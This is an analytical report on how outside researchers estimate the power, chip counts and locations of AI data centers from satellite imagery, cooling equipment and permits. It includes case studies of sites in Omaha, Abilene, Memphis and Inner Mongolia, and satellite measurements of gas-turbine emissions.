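A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts three gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removed. The permitted flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's estimate, based on fans in a photograph, is within 1% of that.

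This agreement confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what 210.5 MW of cooling could support. Google may keep spare towers for maintenance, or may have built the cooling for hotter chips than the first buildings hold. Either way, an outsider can use a count of cooling towers to estimate how much heat the owner has prepared for, but the computers may produce much less. A tower's capacity also depends partly on fan speed, which a still image can't show.

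### From megawatts to chips

The next step divides the IT power by the amount that each chip needs. A chip never runs alone. It shares a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the data hall has further equipment outside the AI servers, so Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by two overheads:

- Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = total 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

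*Server overhead* is an AI server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. *IT overhead* is the site's IT power divided by the power of all its AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every chip type. The number in the second formula is the H100's peak speed. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers.

Suppose a company fills 100 MW of IT power with Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. In its power documentation, Nvidia gives 227 kilowatts (kW) as the highest power setting for a rack of 72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the chip itself at 2.3 kW. The calculation runs as follows:

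1. A rack of 227 kW with 72 chips needs 3.15 kW per chip. Dividing that by the chip's own 2.3 kW gives a server overhead of about 1.37.
2. Multiplying 2.3 kW by 1.37 and by 1.14 gives about 3.6 kW of IT power per chip.
3. Dividing 100 MW by the unrounded figure, 3.594 kW, gives about 27,800 chips.
4. The data sheet from Nvidia lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second for each chip, so together they can perform about 4.87 × 10²⁰.
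5. Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 246,000 H100e.

The reported 2.3 kW does not affect the answer, because the rack figure already includes the chips and the chip power cancels out. It would matter if a tracker knew the chip's power but not the server's. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the two overheads, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia system.

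The estimate is very different if the site uses the previous generation of chips. Lenovo Press lists a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 135 kW, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists each chip at 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The same 100 MW would power more chips, about 46,800, but their combined capacity would be only 118,000 H100e. An outsider who knows the site's power exactly but guesses the wrong chip generation can therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

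Data sheets are also easy to misread. Nvidia's sheet for the GB300 rack lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is twice the figure above. Nvidia has usually quoted speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the numbers in a calculation, and Epoch AI halves those figures because training rarely uses it. But the Rubin sheet gives its 8-bit speed without sparsity, so anyone who halves that figure will underestimate a site's capacity by half. Product names can be ambiguous too. Strictly, a "GB200" is a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI has found that people who write "50,000 GB200" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

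For a 100 MW site, Nvidia advertises 40,000 Rubin chips and 700 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second, or about 354,000 H100e, which is 44% more than the formula gives. The difference comes from a package of design methods and software that, according to Nvidia, fits up to 40% more chips into the same site power. Chips seldom all need their maximum power at the same moment, so the software moves unused power from one rack to another. Nvidia's total counts every chip at its full rated speed, but at the highest power setting, servers for 40,000 chips would need about 126 MW, more than the whole site has. Training leaves less power to share than inference does, so a site used for training would probably gain less.

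This software creates a new difficulty for trackers. Their method depends on a fairly fixed number of watts per chip, so at a site that uses the software they could estimate the power correctly and still miss more than a quarter of the chips.

### Guessing the chip from the owner and the date

Companies don't usually disclose which chips a site holds, so Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the chips and when the building opened. It separately estimates which companies bought which chips each quarter, and assumes a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of the sixth and seventh generations of Google's own TPU. For a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI marks each chip type and count in the database as either a company disclosure or an estimate.

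For Omaha, Epoch AI assumes that every building has the same IT power and that the chips vary with the date.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
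| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Epoch AI projects that the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first, entirely because of the chips it expects Google to have by then. The fourth and fifth buildings did not exist in May 2026. Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land, and it based the fourth building's date on how long the third took. Together, the two account for 78% of the site's projected computing capacity. The projection is reasonable, but it is much less certain than the figure for the first three buildings, and a single total for 2028 would not show that difference.

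The method could also become circular. Epoch AI bases some of its chip ownership estimates, such as those for xAI and in part for Amazon, on its analysis of data centers. If it then used those estimates to work out what is in the same data centers, it would be checking its estimates against themselves. To avoid this, it uses only ownership data from other sources.

A building's design can sometimes indicate which chips are inside. At Abilene, the later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI inferred that they hold the same number of servers, each using a little more power. That fits Nvidia's B300, whose sales were rising at about the right time. If the chips are B200s instead, the estimate of computing capacity would hardly change, because both chips have the same 8-bit speed.

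### Checking the estimate at Stargate Abilene

Outsiders have more evidence to compare at Abilene than at most sites. An aerial image shows chillers around the buildings, gas turbines to one side and the substations that connect the campus to the grid. Crusoe has disclosed the power capacity and the number of chips, and the state has permits and building filings. From this material, Epoch AI made six estimates of the facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW. After comparing the sources, Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

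The formulas can be used to test that choice. Dividing 147 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, close to Crusoe's own figure of 103 MW. Crusoe also disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) per building, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 103 MW by 1.14 to exclude other equipment, then by 50,000 chips, gives about 1.8 kW of server power per chip, or 130 kW for a rack of 72. That is a little below the 135 kW that Lenovo lists for the GB300 rack, roughly as expected for the slightly older chips in the first buildings.

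Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive who told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is again 103 MW per building. However, Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project and may well be quoting the same design document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. The chillers provide a rougher but more independent check.

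It is harder to estimate when a data center starts operating than how much power it can use, because a building can look finished for weeks before its chips are working. Epoch AI judges whether a building is running partly from the parked cars around it. In September 2025, cars were parked in neat rows at the first Abilene building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second, so Epoch AI counted only the first as running. In mid-April 2026, it estimated that four buildings were operating. Days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth started operating in late May.

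Other trackers date the same buildings differently. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, studied the first two with thermal drones and put each at 120 MW. It cites July 31, 2025, as the start date for both, almost five months before Epoch AI's date for the second. The two trackers may define "operational" differently, since a building can have power and its first working racks long before it is full. Epoch AI assumed Oracle would take about three months after the first racks arrived to fill the first building with 50,000 GPUs.

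The evidence is weakest for the last two buildings at Abilene. Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch AI estimated one from Building 8, which in March looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. At the time, Epoch AI believed Building 3 had taken seven more months to start running, so it added seven months to March and recorded both buildings as operational on November 1, 2026. A quarter of the campus's listed 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e depends on that comparison.

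## How accurate and complete is the outside picture?

Once outsiders have found a large AI data center, they can usually estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4, but they have located only about half of the world's AI compute. Accuracy and completeness are separate measures, because a tracker could measure every site on its list perfectly and still miss most of the world's chips.

### Errors at a known site

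The step from cooling equipment to power is the easiest to test because some sites have a second figure to check the estimate against. Based on product specifications, Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice, and in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right.

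Two cases is a very small sample, and both test only the cooling. One is Google's Omaha building, where the computers probably draw well under half the power that the cooling towers could handle.

For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's output with a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values, though a reference value can itself be an estimate. The researchers also tuned the model on the reference data, which reduced the largest error. A model usually fits the data it was tuned on better than new data, so this range is probably too optimistic for newly found sites.

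In a broader estimate that allows for more error, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. If the same rate holds for all 99 sites in the database, about 20 of the figures are off by more than a factor of 1.4, and readers can't tell which ones.

One early mistake was much larger. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building at the Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, nearly 50% more than the power of the whole New Carlisle campus, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over a coil, so the cooling tower model greatly overstated how much heat each fan could remove. The error was easy to catch because the estimate was absurdly high, but a similar mistake that turned 150 MW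 into 250 MW would have produced a normal-looking estimate.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that cooling estimates for the first Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. It describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW, but such a wide range would also fit many other figures. The substations provided a better estimate. The local utility had published a marked-up satellite image showing a planned 150 MW substation, and the federation's analyst saw another about the same size elsewhere on the site. The analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's own announcement.

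Computing capacity is less certain than power because it also depends on the chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published an error range for one site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. They left out one zone because its buildings had so few cooling towers that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four well-cooled buildings in the other two zones. They concluded that three of these four buildings were running from clues such as what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower in one satellite image and, in another, colored "ghosts" on several fans, a sign that the fans were turning.

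Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to guess the site's chips, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is almost four times the bottom. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. That share is plausible, but 6% or 20% would also have been plausible, so the check does little to narrow the range.

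The estimate of Horinger's computing capacity is still good enough for Cottier and Bye's main comparison. They put the capacity of Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's, and it would still be about eight times as large if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range.

Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e, up from 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. The site has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest known by power, so a list only a few months old would rank the two in the wrong order.

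### What satellite images can settle

Heim and Pilz doubted that satellite images reveal much about a site's chips or power, while the Federation of American Scientists defended the images for making broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz are still right about chips. The chip types at Horinger came from sales estimates, and the chip count at Abilene came from Crusoe. Trackers have estimated power better than Heim and Pilz's argument suggests, since most estimates seem to fall within a factor of 1.4. But those are estimates of capacity, and the federation warns against treating them as measurements of the electricity a site uses.

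The federation also accepts that images work poorly for tracking a data center after completion, when parked cars may be the main sign of activity. Its analyst had contributed to Epoch AI's satellite work, so the reply is not an independent test of that method. Most of the remaining dispute is about completeness, because analysts can confirm a site's size from an image only after somebody has found the site.

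### How much compute has a known location

Coverage is the computing capacity at identified sites divided by all the AI computing capacity in use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity at identified sites by adding up the sites in its own data, and estimates the total from its database of chip sales. Chip companies report their revenue to investors but don't publish where the chips go, so the world total is better known than the locations, although it still depends on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

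Outsiders also know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data doesn't capture every owner.

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it had located about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e, a share it reported as about 15%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported 27% for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September. The latest estimate, from December 3, is 46%. The last column of the table subtracts each figure from 100.

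| Date | Sites in the database | Coverage | Compute without a known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% | about 85% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% | about 73% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% | 56% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% | 54% |

Epoch AI's December estimate is that outsiders have located 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That leaves 54% unlocated, with an interval of 21% to 70%. The rise in the located share from 44% to 46% is too small to count as evidence of progress, given how wide the interval is.

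A tracker also has to keep up with growth in global AI computing capacity. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have grown by nearly 30% in the 11 weeks between the last two estimates. To gain two percentage points of coverage over those weeks, the researchers would have had to locate about 35% more capacity than before, partly at new sites and partly in new buildings at old ones.

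The 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. If the world's unlocated AI compute needs as much power per unit, it accounts for about 18 GW, with a range of 4 to 37 GW. The middle estimate is equivalent to more than 180 sites of 100 MW each.

Much of this capacity may not be secret. Epoch AI mostly limits its database to data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many older buildings, even those whose addresses are in a public directory. It also prioritizes the largest sites. The 54% includes everything Epoch has not yet examined, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it companies are trying to hide.

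### What the search misses

The missing sites probably differ from the listed ones, because Epoch AI usually starts its search from something already published. It is more likely to find a project that a company promotes or residents fight than one that attracts no attention. Its researchers expect some sites to be so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. The unlocated half may therefore have different owners, sizes and locations from the located half.

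The sites outsiders miss are probably smaller than the ones they find, because sites under 100 MW attract less attention than gigawatt campuses. Epoch AI warns that there are enough of these smaller sites to add up to a significant amount of compute. Missing them would make an estimate of total compute too low, but it would matter little for locating the largest training runs, since a 60 MW site is too small to host one.

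Researchers can find Amazon's data centers but can't apply the cooling model to them, because Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI has to base its estimates for these sites on other evidence, such as generator permits. It believes one data center of this design can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

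Where local governments don't put permits online, trackers mainly miss the buildings that a company hasn't started. Even a good permit can mislead, because plans change. For instance, construction of Fairwater's second phase paused in January 2025, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the phase would finish late.

Secret leases hide the user of a site even when outsiders know its location and size. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha, for instance, but marks this as "speculative". Such secrecy may be more common than Epoch AI first thought. An earlier version of its methodology, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, described the arrangement at any given data center as "sometimes secret", but Epoch AI has since changed "sometimes" to "often".

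### Outside the United States

Only three of the 60-odd sites in the July database were in China, according to Liang. Either China has few very large AI data centers or outsiders have missed them. Cottier and Bye offer some evidence that China has few. They searched the major Chinese data center hubs, studied several of the largest candidates in depth, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But they could not rule out a large site away from the known hubs.

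Counts by country are also hard to compare, because Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its database more balanced. Some newer trackers cover only US facilities. *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) describes one from the University of Virginia, which the university hopes to use later for comparisons with China.

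*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates data centers abroad. The researchers asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then reviewed the underlying sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Most sources didn't give chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

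| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company or government (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | close to 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

The last row limits what anyone can conclude from the others. US companies' share of investment is 48% if they run none of the projects without an identified operator and 84% if they run all of them. Some of these projects were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and describe the dataset as a sample with particular gaps in China, where they suspect deliberate underreporting. Asking about "sovereign" projects probably also favored the ones that governments like to publicize.

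The operator matters because its home government may be able to make legal demands on it, even when the building is in another country. On that basis, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, including sites on its own soil. They call this a rough approximation, and missing data on China could make it too high.

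### What heat and statistics could add

An ordinary satellite image shows that a cooling plant exists but seldom whether it is running, which a thermal image might show. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that heat from roofs, chillers and substations could be visible from orbit, and points to HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 meters is too coarse to count fans but fine enough to distinguish one data hall from the next.

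SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors proof that a site has started operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. This would help at Abilene, where two trackers' start dates for the second building differ by almost five months. Heat might also help outsiders estimate how much of a site's capacity is in use, which they can't work out from the size of its cooling plant.

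These are a seller's claims, and there is little public evidence to test them. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a thermal image that SatVu's first satellite took of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, before the satellite's camera failed. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images reveal a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay. That shows the heat is detectable over a long period, but dating one building's opening is harder. SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. Cryptocurrency mines give off heat too, so a hot roof doesn't show which kind of chips are inside.

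Statistical classification could help with completeness, because directories already list thousands of data centers whose purpose is unclear. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled a list of 9,946 facilities worldwide from public webpages. They examined records on 451 possible AI sites and confirmed 181. For most of the other facilities, too little is published to tell whether they are AI sites. The researchers labeled these as unknown. Labeling them as ordinary data centers would have taught the model that a site with no public evidence of AI is not an AI site.

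The model looks for features that the confirmed sites share, such as high power capacity, densely packed racks and liquid cooling, and the researchers turn the patterns into simple threshold rules. They test each rule on companies that the model has not seen by calculating its *enrichment*:

- Enrichment = share of known AI sites among the facilities the rule selects ÷ share of known AI sites among all the facilities tested

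If 2% of the facilities in a test are known AI sites, but 10% of those a rule selects are, the rule's enrichment is 5. Searching the selected facilities would turn up known AI sites five times as often as searching at random. Being selected does not prove that a facility is an AI site, and Xie and colleagues describe their model as a screen, not a definitive classifier.

With this method, Xie and colleagues identified 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Their figure includes mixed-use facilities, so it isn't directly comparable with totals for dedicated AI sites. They also followed published expansion plans to 2030. One of the four largest campuses in those plans, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, has no disclosed operator.

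A tracker could use such a screen to choose which of several thousand directory entries to check with an expensive satellite image. The screen would be much less useful for the most secretive sites, because its rules require facts about power, racks or cooling, and the model learned those rules from sites with public evidence of AI use.

### Why national counts disagree

Published counts of all data centers disagree more because of definitions than because of secrecy. Yglesias compared two charts of the leading US states for existing and planned data centers, one from the Pew Research Center and one from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Virginia's total is more than twice Texas's on the Manhattan Institute chart, but its lead is much narrower on the Pew chart.

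Pew counts data centers, while Manhattan adds up their gigawatts. A state with ten 20 MW sites would have five times as many data centers as a state with two 500 MW sites, but only a fifth of the capacity. Yglesias guesses from the two charts that data centers in Texas are smaller on average than those in Virginia.

The charts also use different data and different meanings of "planned". A planned data center can be anything from a project with permits and a signed tenant to a developer's vague proposal, and Yglesias notes that Manhattan has much looser criteria for what it includes. Epoch AI is stricter than either meaning because it includes a data center only once construction has begun.

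Texas ranks first when only AI data centers are counted. Epoch AI covers 15 sites there and 7 in Virginia. Xie and colleagues found that the two states had almost equal AI capacity in 2024, but they expect Texas to have about four times as much as Virginia by 2030.

| What is counted | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|
| All data centers, existing and planned, by number (Pew) | Virginia ahead |
| All data centers, existing and planned, by gigawatts (Manhattan) | Virginia ahead by more than two to one |
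| Large AI data centers in late 2026, by number | Texas 15, Virginia 7 |
| AI-oriented capacity in 2024 | Texas 1.9 GW, Virginia 1.8 GW |
| AI-oriented capacity projected for 2030 | Texas 12.1 GW, Virginia 3.0 GW |

The number of "hyperscale" data centers depends on how the term is defined. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 US facilities with an average capacity of 40 MW. The Congressional Research Service gives a threshold of more than 100 MW, which a facility of that average size would not meet.

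## What has outside observation shown that official statements did not?

Outsiders have also used photographs and pollution measurements to check some of the claims that companies and officials make about individual sites. They have found errors, some of them large, in claims about construction and gas turbines. To work out whose models a site runs, they have relied almost entirely on what companies chose to publish.

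### Khazna's steel structures in Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with eight satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

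The claim about breaking ground was true. A free, low-resolution image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

Khazna reported in a press release on April 21, 2025, that the data center's "steel structures" were complete, but images of the site appear to contradict this. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end of the building, though builders could have done a lot in the 18 days before the press release. In images from May 28 and June 10, they were still laying what looks like concrete over the dark base layer. On August 22, four months after the press release, the thin metal supports on top were only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end still had none.

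The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something other than the metal supports in the images. "Steel structures" has no fixed meaning in a press release. The images show only how far construction had got, so an outsider can't tell whether the company was exaggerating or describing a smaller part of the job.

Khazna changed its schedule in April too, setting December 2026 as the completion date for the "initial project phase". "Operational" and "complete" may be different milestones, but the new date is more than a year later and much easier to believe. According to the federation, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Khazna's first schedule allowed less than a year from the announcement, and its second allows 26 months. By November 2025 the roof was well advanced, which fits the later date.

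Khazna disclosed the delay itself, in the same month that it made its claim about the steel. Someone studying the April 3 image could have ruled out an opening by September 2025, but only a few weeks before the company stopped promising one.

### How many turbines were running in Memphis?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), opened its first Colossus data center in South Memphis in June 2024. It brought in gas turbines to power the chips until the site had a large enough grid connection.

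Local officials said that xAI was running 15 of these turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) obtained aerial photographs that showed 35, and thermal images that showed nearly all of them running. The law center opposed the project, but anyone could count the turbines in its photographs. The blogger Willison (2025), citing the Guardian, reports that the thermal images showed 33 turbines giving off heat, and attributes the figure of 15 to the mayor of Memphis. Although a thermal image captures only one moment, 33 hot turbines are enough to refute a claim that only 15 were in use.

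The separate legal question was whether xAI had needed a permit from the start. The county health department said in August 2024 that the turbines had no air permit, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024), and the county didn't issue the permit for 15 turbines until July 2025. The federation nevertheless describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of an allowance of 15, and Data Center Dynamics also reported that xAI already had permission for 15.

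xAI's side argued that it had not. Willison quotes a speaker in a webinar who said that temporary sources can stay in place for up to 364 days without one. The health department said that the federal Clean Air Act didn't apply to the turbines because they fell under an exemption for "nonroad engines". The NAACP, a civil rights organization that appealed the permit, replied that the exemption is typically for things like construction equipment. It also quotes a later statement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which said that it had historically regulated even portable combustion turbines "as stationary sources". That supports the critics on the general rule, although it is not a ruling on xAI's turbines.

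Photographs were more useful for following what happened next.

| Date | Number of turbines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 35 on site | Photographs from an airplane |
| Spring 2025 | 33 giving off heat | Thermal images |
| July 1, 2025 | 24 on site | Thermal images |
| July 2, 2025 | 15 permitted | County air permit |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 visible | Satellite image |

The law center's July 1 count, reported in Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, also corrects one of xAI's critics. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* states that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after it received the permit, but 11 of the 35 were gone by the day before. The early removals fit the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed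 Over Next Two Months*, a statement on xAI's behalf, which said that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready in the fall.

The federation takes the October count of 12 turbines as a sign that xAI was keeping to its permit, and that count did match the permitted number. But the Tri-State Defender reports that the health department also said the permitted turbines would have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a system that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. An ordinary photograph can't show how well that equipment works or how often the turbines run. The Memphis Flyer describes the turbines as backup power, while the NAACP points out that the permit lets xAI run them around the clock. Repeated thermal images could show which description is closer to the truth.

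The federation's analyst used an image taken in October 2025 to estimate 150 MW for one of the site's substations, which matched what the utility had announced five months earlier. The utility had said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW through an older substation and 142 MW through a new one, and that a further substation would add another 150 MW that fall. The match shows that a substation's size is a reasonable guide to its power, but nobody predicted the figure before the utility announced it.

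The utility's 150 MW figure was also an incomplete measure of the data center's power supply in May 2025, because it did not include the turbines.

### Measuring Colossus 2's pollution from space

Colossus 2, the company's newer Memphis site, gets its power from a gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. In March 2026 the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with SCR. Together they may emit up to about 47 kg an hour of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. But construction was late, and the company kept using temporary turbines on trailers. State records list 69 turbines by August 2026, and only 14 had SCR in late July.

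The state therefore knew how many turbines there were, and a thermal drone had already filmed some of them running, as Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reported. But nobody had measured how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) they emitted. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, using TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, which is far too coarse to show a turbine, but TEMPO can measure the nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in the air below.

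The simplest evidence comes from comparing April to July 2025, before the plant started, with the same months of 2026. Average NO₂ within 10 km rose by 50%, and the highest reading moved from the Memphis urban area to just north of the plant. Winds were slightly weaker in 2026, but not by enough to explain the change. Another power plant is about 1.5 km to the north, but its own monitors recorded only about 20 kg of NOx an hour.

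To turn the readings into an emission rate, the researchers worked in two-week periods:

1. They took the hourly readings without much cloud and dropped those with winds below 3 meters a second.
2. They rotated each reading so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them. A plume that is too faint to see in one reading stands out in the average, because it is always in the same place while the random noise cancels out.
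3. They subtracted the average pattern from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived, to remove the city's own pollution.
4. At several distances downwind, they added up the NO₂ across the plume and multiplied it by the wind speed, which gives the amount passing each hour. They kept the highest fifth of these results. Close to the plant, much of the exhaust has not yet turned into NO₂, and far away the gas has started to break down.
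5. They multiplied by 1.38 to include nitric oxide, the other gas in NOx.
6. They multiplied by 1.78, because the same method gave results that were too low by that factor at seven US power plants with monitors in their smokestacks.

For the months after February 2026, the first five steps give 489 kg an hour, and the correction in the last step raises that to 870. The researchers put the error at ±165 kg (one standard deviation). Uncertainty in the correction factor contributes 68 kg, and variation between the two-week periods contributes 150 kg (√(68² + 150²) ≈ 165).

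| Period | NOx, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| December 2025, first detection | 530 ± 220 |
| Average after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 |
| August 2026, peak | about 1,250 ± 235 |
| Expected from the permit | about 47 |

The average is about 19 times what the permit implies, with a 95% interval of 11 to 26. The correction factor is the easiest step to question, since it nearly doubles the estimate and comes from remote power plants rather than one beside a city. But even the uncorrected 489 kg is about ten times the permit figure, so the main finding doesn't depend on the correction.

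Most of the pollution came from temporary turbines without SCR, which ran while the company built the permanent ones, so the result does not prove that the 41 permitted turbines were emitting 19 times their limit. Whether the company could legally run the temporary turbines is again in dispute. In a notice of intent to sue, Earthjustice alleges that xAI began installing turbines at Southaven on August 1, 2025, without the necessary air permits. Gauld and colleagues establish how far the plant's actual emissions were from those described in the permit, but not who was at fault.

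The measurement was possible mainly because the emissions were so large. It also helped that the plant was new, which gave the researchers months of earlier readings to subtract, and that the nearest power plant was fairly clean. At 47 kg an hour, the plume would have been undetectable. A plant could therefore exceed its permit without producing a visible plume on a satellite map, so the absence of a plume would not prove compliance.

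An outsider also could not easily estimate the computing capacity from the pollution. The researchers calculate that the turbines without SCR emitted about 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, but they got that rate by dividing the emissions by the turbine capacity in state records. Using it to estimate the plant's power would only reproduce the state's capacity figure.

### Reading Horinger with few public records

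Cottier and Bye had few official claims to test at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei's documents describe servers there for training and running large models, and according to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings. It was useful to find out how much of this existed and was working.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases its estimate of 81,000 H100e on a dated history of each building. The table shows the evidence and what each building adds to the totals.

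| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | IT power added | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Finished exterior, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 2026 | Finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 2026 | Finished exterior, moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government notice of completion in September | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
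| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | Under construction in August 2026 | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

Moving fans are visible in satellite images because the camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade leaves a colored smear. The smear shows that the cooling is on, but not how hard the computers are working. In March 2026 the researchers saw no vapor above Building 4, and a crane still stood over it, so they didn't count it as fully running until May.

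For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that the building had passed through a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, then added three months for installing the servers. The resulting date could easily be wrong by a month or two in either direction.

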